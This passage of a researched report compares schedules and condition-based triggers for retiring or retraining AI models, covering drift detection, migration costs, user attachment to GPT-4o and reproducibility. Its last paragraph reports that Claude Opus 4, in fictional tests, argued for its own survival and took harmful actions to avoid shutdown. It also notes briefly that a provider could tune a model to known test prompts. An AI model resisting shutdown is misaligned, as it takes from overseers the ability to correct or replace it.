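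A cheaper method tracks the log probabilities that some APIs report for the most likely next tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these values. The values fluctuate even when the model has not changed, so the test averages them over several requests and compares the averages from two periods. It can detect a single step of further training.

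In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a way to detect changes in a model without log probabilities. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, reported log probabilities. They search for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. With randomness at its minimum, the model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

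The AUC in the table is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The last row comes from the 2026 study, which used a different set of models, so small differences from the other rows mean little.

| Test | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
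| 100 algebra questions, asked repeatedly | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing samples of text, as Gao and colleagues do | 0.670 | $146 |
| Prompts with tied tokens | 0.9 | $2.20 |

Chauvin and colleagues also tested both their methods on real services. In the 2025 study, they followed 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. None of the providers they asked confirmed a change, though one said it made changes regularly. In 2026, they followed 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, showing that the host had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer model twice the size.

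Real changes are rare enough that false alarms could easily outnumber them. The 2025 study found 0.86 suspected changes per service per year, while an hourly check runs 8,760 times a year. If one check in a thousand gave a false alarm, each service would have about nine a year. To avoid this, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the signal rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. That rule must miss some small changes, so the method's detection rate in practice is probably lower than its AUC suggests.

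These tests detect change, and a change can be an improvement, so a customer who gets an alarm still has to rerun their own quality tests. An unchanged model will also pass every time, even if its knowledge is out of date.

### User reports and incident counts

Some faults reach users before any monitor detects them. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) collected 50 failures of deployed AI systems, 36 of them from verifiable public sources. Of those 36, 53% were silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a user's complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later.

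That percentage is hard to apply to AI systems in general. Two of Bajaj's six classes of failure count as silent by definition, which pushes the figure up. Companies also have little reason to publish faults that an alarm caught quickly, and faults that nobody noticed can't be in the collection. Bajaj's individual cases are more persuasive. In one, from a study by Pandey, a monitor that tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem, because accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while the variety of the system's outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

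Bajaj distinguishes faults that an available monitor would have caught, if installed, from faults that none of the system's signals could reveal. Most deployment failures involving evaluation, integration or model drift were of the first kind, so such failures could be detected by adding the monitor.

Complaints helped Anthropic find its 2025 serving bugs, but they are hard to use as a trigger. Their number rises with the number of users, so the owner should count complaints per thousand requests. Serious incidents are usually too rare for even a rate to be reliable. A hospital that averages one a month will see three or more by chance in about one month out of 12. It would do better to investigate every incident than to wait for the count to reach a limit.

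### What outsiders can check

Regulators and customers often rely on the safety tests a provider publishes at launch. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether both groups can tell if those tests still describe the model in service. They scored nine providers on what they disclose about versions, changes, retirement and safety tests. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

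Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they are using is the one the provider tested. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without specifying which snapshot it covers, while customers call a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07. Only Anthropic names the exact version it tested, and outsiders still have to trust that the API is serving that version. Six of the nine also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

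The scores measure only what providers disclose, so a provider with a low score may still test its models carefully. One person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence. The central finding is unlikely to depend on having a single scorer, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. They also show that verification is technically possible. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each model version with a code computed from its contents, so a user can confirm that a model is identical to a tested version.

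Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for providers:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Behaviour (they call it drift) | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts move past a limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | Any change to parts such as the system prompt, filters, tools or computing budget | Disclose the change within a set time |

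The component trigger looks the most practical, because a provider knows when it edits a system prompt and doesn't have to detect the change. Two of the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026, the lower reasoning effort and the request for shorter messages, would have activated this trigger on the days Anthropic made them. The other two triggers need numerical limits, and Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations. They also warn that a provider could tune its model to a known set of test prompts while the model's behaviour changes on other prompts, and suggest rotating the tests or keeping some private.

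These triggers lead to more testing or more disclosure, not to retirement, so someone still has to decide what to do with a bad result.

### From a signal to a retirement

A usable retirement trigger needs a limit, a person who owns the decision, a deadline and a fallback model.

Under such a rule, the bank could check 1,000 random payments with customers each week. If more than 4% of the model's decisions were wrong two weeks in a row, the head of fraud would have three working days to choose between repairing and replacing the model. If the error rate were not back under 4% within two weeks, payments would go to the fallback.

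The bank sets the alarm at 4%, below the 5% true error rate it wants to catch, because a small sample will often come out a little low. A sound model with a 3% error rate would break the rule by chance about once in 20 years. A model with a 5% error rate would break it within the first two weeks 84% of the time. The bank can adjust these odds by checking more payments or changing the limit. The rule covers only measured errors, so dangerous behaviour that monitoring misses needs separate treatment.

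Bajaj suggests setting stricter limits for systems that make critical decisions than for experimental ones. The owner should be someone who can approve a replacement, since an engineer who can't will probably just pass the alarm on. The deadline matters most when the evidence is unclear, because otherwise the owner can always wait for another week of data.

The bank also needs to run its weekly test on the fallback, or it may replace a model that is wrong 5% of the time with one that is wrong 7% of the time. If it rents the fallback, it should also check the fallback's retirement date. A customer who kept GPT-5.2 as a fallback for GPT-5.1 would lose the fallback five months before the main model.

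## Which works better when schedules and triggers are tested against each other?

A bank that works to set up a good trigger may still get worse results than one that replaces its model every January. Several groups have compared schedules and triggers on the same data. They all tested retraining rather than retirement, so their results apply to retirement only to the extent that a new model fixes whatever went wrong with the old one.

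The largest comparison is by Dasari, who ran 3,933 simulations in 2026. In each one, a model predicts an answer for every case in a stream, and the correct answer arrives immediately afterward. Halfway through, the relation between cases and answers changes suddenly, gradually, or back and forth. The owner can retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times per stream. In the main experiments, a new model takes 11 to 520 steps to train and deploy, and the old one keeps working in the meantime.

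Dasari compared three retraining rules with never retraining. The first is a schedule that spreads retrainings evenly over the stream. The second is an error threshold that triggers retraining when more than 27% of the last 200 predictions were wrong. The third triggers retraining when ADWIN, which compares recent errors with older ones, signals a change. The table gives the accuracy of frozen models, whose weights stay fixed between retrainings, on artificial data after the drift.

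| Rule | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Under sudden drift, the schedule beat the error threshold by 8.6 percentage points and ADWIN by 9.0. Under gradual drift, it beat them by 9.8 and 16.0 points. All four gaps are statistically significant. The triggers did better only under recurring drift, where the error threshold led by 4.1 points, but chance could explain that lead (corrected p = 0.14).

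The schedule also did best on two real datasets. On records of network traffic, some of it malicious, it reached 88.4% after a sudden drift, compared with 78.0% for the error threshold and 61.8% for ADWIN. On LendingClub loans it averaged 70.4%, compared with 69.2% for ADWIN and 66.7% for the threshold, and its results varied only about a third as much as the threshold's. These results are weaker evidence because Dasari built only three streams from each dataset, too few for reliable significance tests, and added artificial drift to the real data.

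### Why the triggers lost

The error threshold used 66–77% of its retrainings before the drift, when they could not help, compared with about half for the schedule and 14–31% for ADWIN. When deployment was fast, the threshold almost always used its full budget, an average of 11.7 retrainings, before the drift and made none after it. Its accuracy after a sudden drift was then 49.3%, about the same as with no retraining.

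Surprisingly, slow deployment helped the threshold rule, whose accuracy after a sudden drift rose to 71.7% with a delay of 520 steps. The rule could not start a new retraining while one was in progress, so on average it made only 3.7 before the drift and had enough retrainings left to make 4.2 afterwards. The schedule's accuracy fell by less than a point because of the delay, so the two rules perform about equally when deployment is slow. The 8.6-point gap between them is an average over short, medium and long delays, and most of it comes from the short ones.

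Repeated firing probably explains much of this. The trigger uses the last 200 predictions, but a new model can arrive after only 11 steps. Unless the simulator clears that window after each retraining, the old model's errors stay in it and set off the trigger again. A bank could avoid this by making its trigger wait for a full window of results from the new model. Dasari's result therefore counts mainly against triggers that can fire again immediately.

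ADWIN had the opposite problem. It used only 30% of its budget on gradual drift, which it has difficulty detecting in a short window. Long delays made this worse. With the longest delay in the main experiments, ADWIN used 23% of its budget across all kinds of drift, because a retraining already in progress blocked some of its few alarms.

Delays can disrupt a schedule too. Twenty retrainings in 10,000 steps means one every 500 steps, but if each takes 520 steps, the schedule has to skip every other one. Similarly, a customer that needs ten weeks to test and adopt a new commercial model can't keep up with a provider that replaces it after eight, as Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

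Dasari ranks the rules by accuracy alone, so a rule gets no credit for using fewer retrainings than it is allowed. This favours the schedule, which uses nearly all of them. Under gradual drift, the schedule led to about 1,050 fewer errors (21.1% of 5,000 predictions) than never retraining. It used about 11 retrainings, or one for every 100 errors avoided. In the first section's example, a retraining costs the bank as much as 10,000 errors, so never retraining would be the cheapest rule for this short stream.

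The choice of rule hardly mattered when the model also adjusted its weights after every case. None of 54 comparisons showed a difference large enough to matter in practice, compared with 44 of 54 for frozen models. On the artificial data, accuracy was 77.4% without retraining and 77.1% with scheduled retraining. The model had already adapted by the time any rule triggered retraining. The results for frozen models are the ones that apply to commercial snapshots. A bank that waits six weeks for its labels couldn't update its model this quickly either.

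The study has other limits. Dasari used a simple linear model, and larger models may behave differently. Labels also arrived without delay. Dasari expects late labels to make triggers perform even worse, which seems right because schedules don't depend on measured errors. Dasari is the only author, but the code and the results of every run are public for others to check.

### An experiment without false alarms

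Nigenda and colleagues got the opposite result in an older experiment at Amazon. Their model had one input, x, and the right answer was ax + b. After every 100 cases, a and b shifted by a random amount that averaged 1. One version retrained at fixed intervals, and the other when its typical error over the last 100 cases passed a limit. Each retraining cost one unit and immediately made the model perfect.

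Nigenda and colleagues repeated this many times with different intervals and limits. For the same number of retrainings, the trigger gave clearly lower errors.

The design made this close to the best possible case for a trigger. The right answers contained no noise, so a newly retrained model made no errors. Any later error meant drift, and the trigger could not give a false alarm. The shifts also varied in size, which let the trigger wait through small ones and react to large ones, while the schedule treated them all alike. Dasari's model, by contrast, was wrong 23.8% of the time before anything changed, so its trigger had to detect drift among ordinary errors.

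### Asking whether an update is worth its price

The owner wants to know whether a new model would save more than it costs, but a drift detector only detects that something has changed.

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) presents CARA, an algorithm that decides when to retrain a model based partly on which predictions its users need. In the paper's example, an estate agent uses a model to predict house prices. If the price of studio flats changes but customers only ask about mansions, retraining gains very little. CARA measures how much worse the model does on new data than on its training data, giving more weight to errors on cases like those customers ask about. It retrains the model when this loss passes a limit, which it sets by replaying past data and picking the value that would have cost least.

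They tuned a schedule on past data in the same way, and compared both with two standard drift detectors, ADWIN and DDM. DDM looks for a rise in the error rate. The table shows how much more each rule cost than the best choices in hindsight, averaged over a range of retraining costs, for four of their nine data streams.

| Data | Cost-aware trigger | Tuned schedule | ADWIN | Never retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
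| Electricity prices | 8% | 64% | 286% | 17% |
| Flight delays | 6% | 5% | 86% | 141% |
| Forest types | 26% | 38% | 74% | 189% |
| Artificial data with regular cycles | 18% | 16% | 163% | 141% |

In Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's tests with random forests, the tuned schedule cost less than both detectors on all nine streams, and the cost-aware trigger beat the schedule on seven. The detectors did badly because they didn't account for the cost of retraining. On the electricity data, the detector ADWIN retrained 20 times on average, compared with 2.4 times for the cost-aware trigger. Even the tuned schedule cost more on that data than never retraining. The schedule's lead over the detectors depends partly on the type of model, since it shrank to seven of the nine streams with logistic regression.

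Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's schedule did well on data with regular cycles, where Dasari's did worst. Dasari set the interval by dividing the length of the stream by the budget, so retraining coincided with a change only by chance. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis chose both the interval and the starting point to fit past data. A schedule can therefore suit seasonal changes if the owner knows when they happen.

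Regol and colleagues forecast the errors of models that don't exist yet. They fit a simple regression to a record of how earlier models did on later data, then use it to predict a model's error from its training date, the date of use, the gap between them and the size of the shift in the data. Their method then estimates the total future cost with and without retraining, and retrains if the 95th percentile of the estimate, a deliberately pessimistic figure, is lower with a new model.

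This method had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA had a slightly lower cost on the seventh, flight delays. Among the simpler rules, ADWIN had a lower cost than the tuned schedule on six of the seven datasets, though never by more than 6%, whereas Mahadevan and Mathioudakis had found that the tuned schedule did better than ADWIN.

The number of chances to retrain probably accounts for much of the reversal. On the electricity data, the published costs imply only about eight decision points per trial. ADWIN and the schedule each retrained about once, so ADWIN had little opportunity to retrain unnecessarily. Regol and colleagues also deployed each new model as soon as they had trained it, which helps any rule that reacts to events.

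Their method does better than the simpler rules because it responds to the price of retraining. They express that price as a ratio:

α = c / (e·N)

Here c is the cost of one retraining, e is the cost of one error, and N is the number of predictions per period. For the bank, α is $20,000 / ($2 × 100,000), or 0.1. The table shows each rule's results on the electricity data when α is 0.1 and when it is much higher.

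| Rule | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Accuracy at α = 0.1 | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Accuracy at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of costs | 2.5 | 75% | 0.1 | 68% |
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 70% | 1.0 | 70% |
| Tuned schedule | 1.0 | 69% | 1.0 | 69% |
| Best choice in hindsight | 5.6 | 83% | 0.0 | 66% |

Regol and colleagues also prove a limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. Over T periods, the best number of retrainings is at most

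T − √(α/L)

where L is the largest difference in error rate, on the same data, between models trained one period apart. If the bank's error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points for each month of a model's age, L is 0.001 and √(0.1/0.001) is 10. A bank that plans ten months ahead should therefore not retrain at all, and one that plans a year ahead should retrain at most twice.

The best number of retrainings can be lower than this limit. Suppose the bank retrains once, halfway through a 20-month planning period. The new model would be one percentage point better for the remaining ten months. That would avoid 10,000 errors and save $20,000, just enough to cover the retraining. Over a shorter period, retraining would lose money. With drift this slow, the bank has no reason to replace its model every January.

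A practical drawback of forecasting is that it needs a record of several past models tested on later data. In their main experiments, Regol and colleagues had seven earlier periods to learn from. A bank that has used only one or two models would have to create this record by training models on older data and testing them on newer payments. It can't do this for a commercial model it rents, but it can build up a record by running each new release on a fixed archive of its own payments.

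### What machine maintenance adds

Maintenance engineers have compared the same two rules for parts that wear out, and some of their studies show when monitoring stops being worthwhile, most simply because of its cost. In *Maintenance cost study for deteriorating systems*, Bouvard, Artus and colleagues (2008) simulated a truck part whose wear builds up in small random steps until it fails. A planned replacement costs 100 and a failure costs 500, the same ratio as in the bank example. For each rule, they looked for the cheapest settings, including the time between inspections.

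Under steady conditions, monitoring was cheaper than an age limit only if each inspection cost less than 11% of a planned replacement. When harder use sometimes made the part wear twice as fast, that threshold rose to 46%. For a bank whose planned replacement costs $20,000, the thresholds are $2,200 and $9,200 per check. If the bank spends $5,000 each time it asks customers about a sample of payments, an age limit would be cheaper in the steady case and monitoring would be cheaper in the changing one.

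In the steady case, lifetimes vary by only about a fifth around their average, so age indicates condition unusually well. Monitoring would be more useful for AI models with less regular lifetimes. But the simulation also favors monitoring, because its inspections always measure wear correctly, unlike real tests of AI models.

Freeman, van Kessel and Verhagen included imperfect measurements in a study at the airline KLM, *Age and Condition-Based Preventive Replacement Timing for Periodic Aircraft Maintenance Checks*. They used repair records for an air-conditioning compressor, covering about 570 failures and 910 units that were still working. The failure rate rose with age, following a Weibull distribution with a shape of 2, as in the earlier rising-rate example. A repair cost about $10,000 before failure and $25,000 after. Mechanics could act only at checks 1,500 flight hours apart, and the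 sensors gave 1,000 hours' warning. The failure data were real, but the researchers assumed a value for the detector's accuracy.

| Rule | Cost per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Repair only after failure | $1.88 |
| Age limit | $1.80 |
| Monitoring, same alarm limit at every age | $1.73 |
| Monitoring, alarm limit depends on age | $1.62 |
| Perfect detector | $1.16 |

Even the perfect detector misses about a third of the failures, because 500 of every 1,500 hours fall outside its warning time. The missed-defect formula in the section on planned replacement gives the same share.

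The study's costs and lifetimes also give a rough estimate of how inaccurate the detector could be before the age limit became cheaper. A detector that caught every fault within its warning time would lose its advantage if it gave false alarms for about 17% of sound compressors at each check. A detector with no false alarms would need to catch only about 11% of those faults to beat the age limit. If arranging a repair took about 900 of the 1,000 hours of warning, even a perfect detector would save nothing compared with the age limit. Monitoring can beat the age limit this easily because the age limit saves only 4% compared with waiting for failure.

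The cheapest realistic rule combined age with condition. It ignored the detector at the first three checks, then responded to weaker and weaker signs of trouble as the compressor got older. This works because an alarm on an old compressor is much better evidence of a fault. At one setting, the detector catches 68% of coming failures and gives false alarms for 15% of sound compressors. At 1,500 hours, about 2% of compressors are going to fail within the warning time, so only about one alarm in 13 is real. At 15,000 hours, about 13% are, so two alarms in five are real.

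A bank could do the same by lowering its alarm limit as its model ages, but only for faults that become more likely with age. Dasari suggested a different combination for AI models, retraining them on a basic schedule and also when a detector signals drift, but did not test it.

De Jonge, Teunter and Tinga (2017), in *The influence of practical factors on the benefits of condition-based maintenance*, name five things that strongly affect how well monitoring does compared with a schedule: how the item deteriorates, how serious a failure is, how long a repair takes to set up, how accurate the measurements are, and how much items vary in the level of deterioration at which they fail. The last could be a particular problem for language models, because the same drop in a test score may be harmless to one customer and ruin another's product.

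Staff shortages can have the same effect as a long set-up time, as they did in the simulation of TenneT's transformers. A company that learns of a fault in its AI model but has nobody free to test a replacement is in a similar position.

### Which rule suits which circumstances

Six rows of the table rest on retraining experiments and three on studies of machines. None rests on retirements of AI models.

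| Circumstances | Rule favoured | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, noisy errors, one lasting change, few retrainings allowed | Schedule | Retraining (Dasari) |
| Conditions switch back and forth at times the owner can't predict | Error threshold, by a margin that may be chance | Retraining (Dasari) |
| Conditions follow a regular cycle that the owner knows | Schedule fitted to the cycle | Retraining (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis) |
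| Model learns from every new case and labels arrive at once | No clear difference, so the cheapest | Retraining (Dasari) |
| Errors come only from drift and a new model works immediately | Error threshold | Retraining (Nigenda and colleagues) |
| Owner knows the cost of an update and has records of past models | Trigger based on whether the update pays | Retraining (Regol and colleagues; Mahadevan and Mathioudakis) |
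| Wear is measurable, checks are cheap and warning is long | Condition-based replacement | Machines (Bouvard and colleagues; Freeman and colleagues) |
| Failure rate rises with age and the detector is imperfect | Trigger that becomes more sensitive with age | Machines (Freeman and colleagues) |
| Failure rate rises with age, but checks are expensive or planning uses up the warning time | Age limit | Machines (Bouvard and colleagues; calculation from Freeman and colleagues) |

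## What does a retirement cost, and how much warning do users get?

The bank counts a planned replacement as costing 1 unit and a failure as costing 5. The planned switch is cheaper because the bank can test the new model first and make the change on a quiet day. Most software that depends on rented models seems to get no such preparation. In Kim's study of open-source projects, an estimated 82% of moves away from a retired commercial model happened after the model had shut down.

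### How late the projects were

Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for commits (saved changes to a program) whose descriptions included both a retired model's name and a word such as "deprecated" or "migrate". The search found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects from 2024 to 2026. Of these, 5,139 matched a retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 of those involved models that had already shut down.

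Two graduate researchers then independently labeled a sample of 300 matched commits. Only 62% were genuine migrations. The rest mostly updated lists of models, moved a program to the retired model rather than away from it, or just mentioned the model's name. These false matches were more common before a shutdown, so correcting for them raised the share of late migrations from 72% to 82%.

The two readers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a breakage, and 14% as tidying up. Multiplying 82% by 40% suggests that about one migration in three repaired a program whose model was already gone. The true share could be higher, because some programmers don't describe the symptom, and abandoned projects leave no commit to count.

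Repairs were also slow. Only 9% of late migrations came within a week of the shutdown, and 27% within a month. Kim concludes that a retirement typically leaves an application broken for weeks, though some of these applications may have had no users at the time. In 14 of 180 genuine migrations, the program had failed silently, returning normal-looking output instead of an error. One program for identifying dog breeds, for example, returned "Golden Retriever" every time.

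These figures weaken the case for replacing models on a schedule. If a third of planned switches end in an outage that costs as much as any other failure, the average planned switch costs 2.3 units instead of 1. In the earlier example with a rising failure rate, the best replacement age then rises from 12.3 months to about 24, and the saving over waiting for failure drops from 28% to about 5%. This is probably a pessimistic case, because an outage may cost less than a model that gives wrong answers unnoticed, but a bank still gains little from setting retirement dates if it misses them.

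### How much notice helps

The table gives the share of migrations that came after the shutdown for each retirement with at least 20 commits. The shares are not corrected for false matches.

| What retired | Company | Days of notice | Late migrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | Anthropic | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 61 | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Anthropic | 62 | 97% |
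| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 62 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Anthropic | 76 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic | 114 | 98% |
| DALL-E 2 and 3 | OpenAI | 179 | 81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | OpenAI | 181 | 59% |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 182 | 79% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | OpenAI | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | OpenAI | 234 | 71% |
| Assistants API | OpenAI | 365 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 365 or more, movable date | 47% |

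Kim's regression on the OpenAI and Anthropic commits implies that doubling the notice period cuts the odds of a late migration by 61–65%. This estimate probably depends heavily on the Assistants API. In the other rows combined, 86% of migrations were late with two to four months' notice and 78% were late with six to eight months' notice. The regression would predict below 60% for the longer notice period.

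The Assistants API retirement was also different because it removed an endpoint, a service that programs call, so developers had to rewrite code instead of changing a model's name. They may have planned early because there was so much work to do. Apart from Google's, every notice in the table of under four months came from Anthropic and every longer one came from OpenAI, so differences between the two companies' customers could be mistaken for an effect of notice length. Among Anthropic's retirements, the one with the longest notice had the most late migrations, though this is based on only 53 commits.

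A year's firm notice probably prevents many outages. Extending the notice from two months to six seems to help much less, and the retirements of the GPT-4 vision preview and o1-mini give little reason to think six months is enough.

A provider that gave longer notice would lose few customers, since only 8% of migrations went to a different company. It would need hardware to keep the old model running, though. Kim suggests a cheaper measure, which is to put a warning in the API's responses. Emails go to the account's creator, who may be a contractor who left long ago, and several developers learned of a retirement only when their requests failed.

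### What has to change in the code

How much work a migration takes depends mostly on what else the application does with the model. Kim grouped the migrations by the code they changed and calculated the median for each group.

| Type of application | Share of migrations | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts and uses the answers | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Lets the model call tools or act as an agent | 13% | 5 | 63 |
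| Searches documents and gives the model the results | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

When Kim kept only the migrations that both readers had confirmed, the three heavier types looked more alike, with medians of 224 to 411 added lines. Simple applications still needed about seven. Most projects therefore need only a tiny fix, but they still made it late. The heavier applications were late about as often as the simple ones, or somewhat less often.

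Lines of code don't measure the work of checking that the new model does the job. Few projects seem to have done this work, since only 4.5% of the commit messages mention any kind of evaluation or regression test. A bank has to run those tests, so each switch will take it far more work than changing six lines of code.

### A standby for the day a trigger fires

A company that retires models by age can announce the date at launch, as Microsoft does. A company that uses a trigger cannot announce a date so far ahead, and the amount of warning depends on the fault. If the bank's error rate climbs by 0.1 percentage points a month, an alarm at 4% comes ten months before the rate reaches 5%. If somebody discovers that the model helps thieves get payments approved, the bank may want it out of service the same day.

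Projects that were late with 60 days' notice would hardly manage with three days. Condition-based retirement for sudden faults therefore depends on a standby, a second model that the owner has already tested and can switch to at once. Customers of providers that retire models by age also need a standby, because a provider may still withdraw a dangerous model early.

A standby model that accepts the same requests can still answer them differently. Ku and Siddiqui compared models hosted by the company Groq on 50 approve-or-decline decisions. Switching from Llama 3.3 70B to Groq's recommended replacement, GPT-OSS 120B, reversed 19 decisions, including 18 of the old model's 23 approvals. A program that switched automatically would have shown no error.

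Ku and Siddiqui made this comparison after the fact from existing outputs, and the two models had run with different settings, including a longer answer limit for the new one. With 50 cases, the true reversal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 52%. Ordinary randomness can't explain the reversals, though, since repeating a case on the same model changed the decision in only about 2% of model-case pairs.

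Some developers route their calls through a layer of software that can switch between models. Only 3% of the migrations happened in projects that already had such a layer, and 70% of those were late, about the same as the rest. The median migration added 20 lines in projects with a layer and 8 in projects without one, which doesn't support Kim's view that the layer makes the fix smaller. The difference may be because larger projects are more likely to use a layer. Either way, the layer is of little use until somebody has tested a second model.

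A supporter of triggers could reply that the advance notice an age rule gives helps little in practice. Every model in Kim's table had a published date, and most projects missed it. Dates also change. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, it listed an earliest shutdown date. It later set a firm date of March 31, 2026, then in early March postponed it to June 1. Migrations stayed at 23 to 29 a week from February to July, with no surge before either date, and there was no surge in repairs after the shutdown. By contrast, in the first week after three of Anthropic's firm retirements, fixes were 25 times their earlier weekly rate.

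The reply is partly right, because developers have little reason to hurry for a date they expect to slip, and an age limit with routine extensions would lead them to expect delays. But the movable date did not do worse than a firm short one. Even after the correction for false matches, 64% of migrations from Google's models were late, compared with 89% for Anthropic's. There may have been no wave of repairs because Google shut the model down gradually or because the projects in the sample depended on it less, but Kim can't tell which.

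Projects also don't seem to learn from a missed date. Among 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73% of migrations were late the first time and 73% were late in subsequent retirements, though the later repairs came sooner. A bank that wants its staff to meet a retirement date would do better to make the program's automated checks fail a month beforehand than to rely on staff to remember the date.

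### People who wanted GPT-4o back

People who talk to a model in an app have no code to rewrite, but they may lose something its successor lacks. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o. It argued that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that people had missed. Business, enterprise and education customers had 64 days, until April 3, to keep using GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI has since given individuals more notice. Its *Model Release Notes* record that in May 2026 it gave 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5.

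Users who opposed the removals posted on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English posts from nine days around the first removal. About 13% of the posts described relying on the model for work, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One user who ran a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow". Lai concludes that taking away users' choice of model helped turn private complaints into a protest about rights, although the data show only a correlation between the two.

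*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analyzes 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts over a longer period, August 2025 to March 2026. A language model sorted the posts into categories. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Among posts that made a demand, 42% called for access to be restored or maintained, and only 12% called for fairer transition terms, such as longer notice or a better substitute.

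Neither study can show how common these feelings were, because people chose to post, a few hundred accounts wrote everything in Lai's sample, and Wu has so far published only preliminary checks of the sorting. The posts do suggest that longer notice would have done more for people who used GPT-4o for work than for people who were attached to it. Some of the attached users were still campaigning for the model in October, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. One supporter had proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights as an archive, so that the company would not have to keep running the model itself.

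This cost is higher with age-based retirement, which removes models that still work well and that people still want. But attachment also makes a faulty model harder to withdraw. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that attachment shortens the time in which providers and regulators can still change a model's behaviour effectively, and recommends gradual rollouts, clear retirement schedules and a short overlap between old and new models. If attachment builds up with use, as Wu believes, a provider might find it easier to replace a companion-like model after one year than after three, but nobody has tested this.

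### Results that nobody can repeat

A scientist who used a model in a study needs the same model to repeat the study. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* counted 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the model had retired by publication or was due to retire within two years, including 2.9% where it had already retired. Of the 101 papers that used Gemini 1.5 Pro, 43 appeared after its retirement.

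The 42% must now be too low, because the study treated GPT-4o, which accounts for 15% of the mentions, as having no retirement date, and OpenAI has since announced one for January 2027. A paper that used a retired model can still be useful, though. Readers can check its statistics if the researchers saved the model's outputs, and can try the same prompts on another model, which may be a better test of whether the finding holds generally.

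Some models disappear much faster. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, compared eight open models through one commercial service, and within ten weeks four of them were no longer available there. Sarkar had excluded another model because every request to it failed. Sarkar later suspected that a time limit in the test software was to blame, but could not check because that model had been retired too. Another researcher could in principle run these models elsewhere, but the largest of the eight has 675 billion parameters and needs costly hardware.

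Retirement can also affect people who want to challenge a model's decision. Ku and Siddiqui point out that the EU's AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems keep technical documents for ten years and logs for at least six months. Neither rule requires anyone to keep the model usable. A person refused a loan could read the record two years later, but might be unable to find out whether the same model would have approved the application with a different postcode.

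A published earliest retirement date lets researchers choose a model that will outlast their study, whereas retirement triggered by a condition could end the study halfway through. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk* recommends using open-weight models for work that others must be able to repeat, and archiving the weights alongside the paper. This protects researchers whether models are retired by age or by condition.

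### Safety, welfare and Claude Opus 3

Anthropic's 2025 commitments list four downsides of retiring models. Two are losses to users and to researchers. The third is a safety risk, because some Claude models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially if its successor did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when none were available, it took harmful actions to avoid shutdown. The fourth, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

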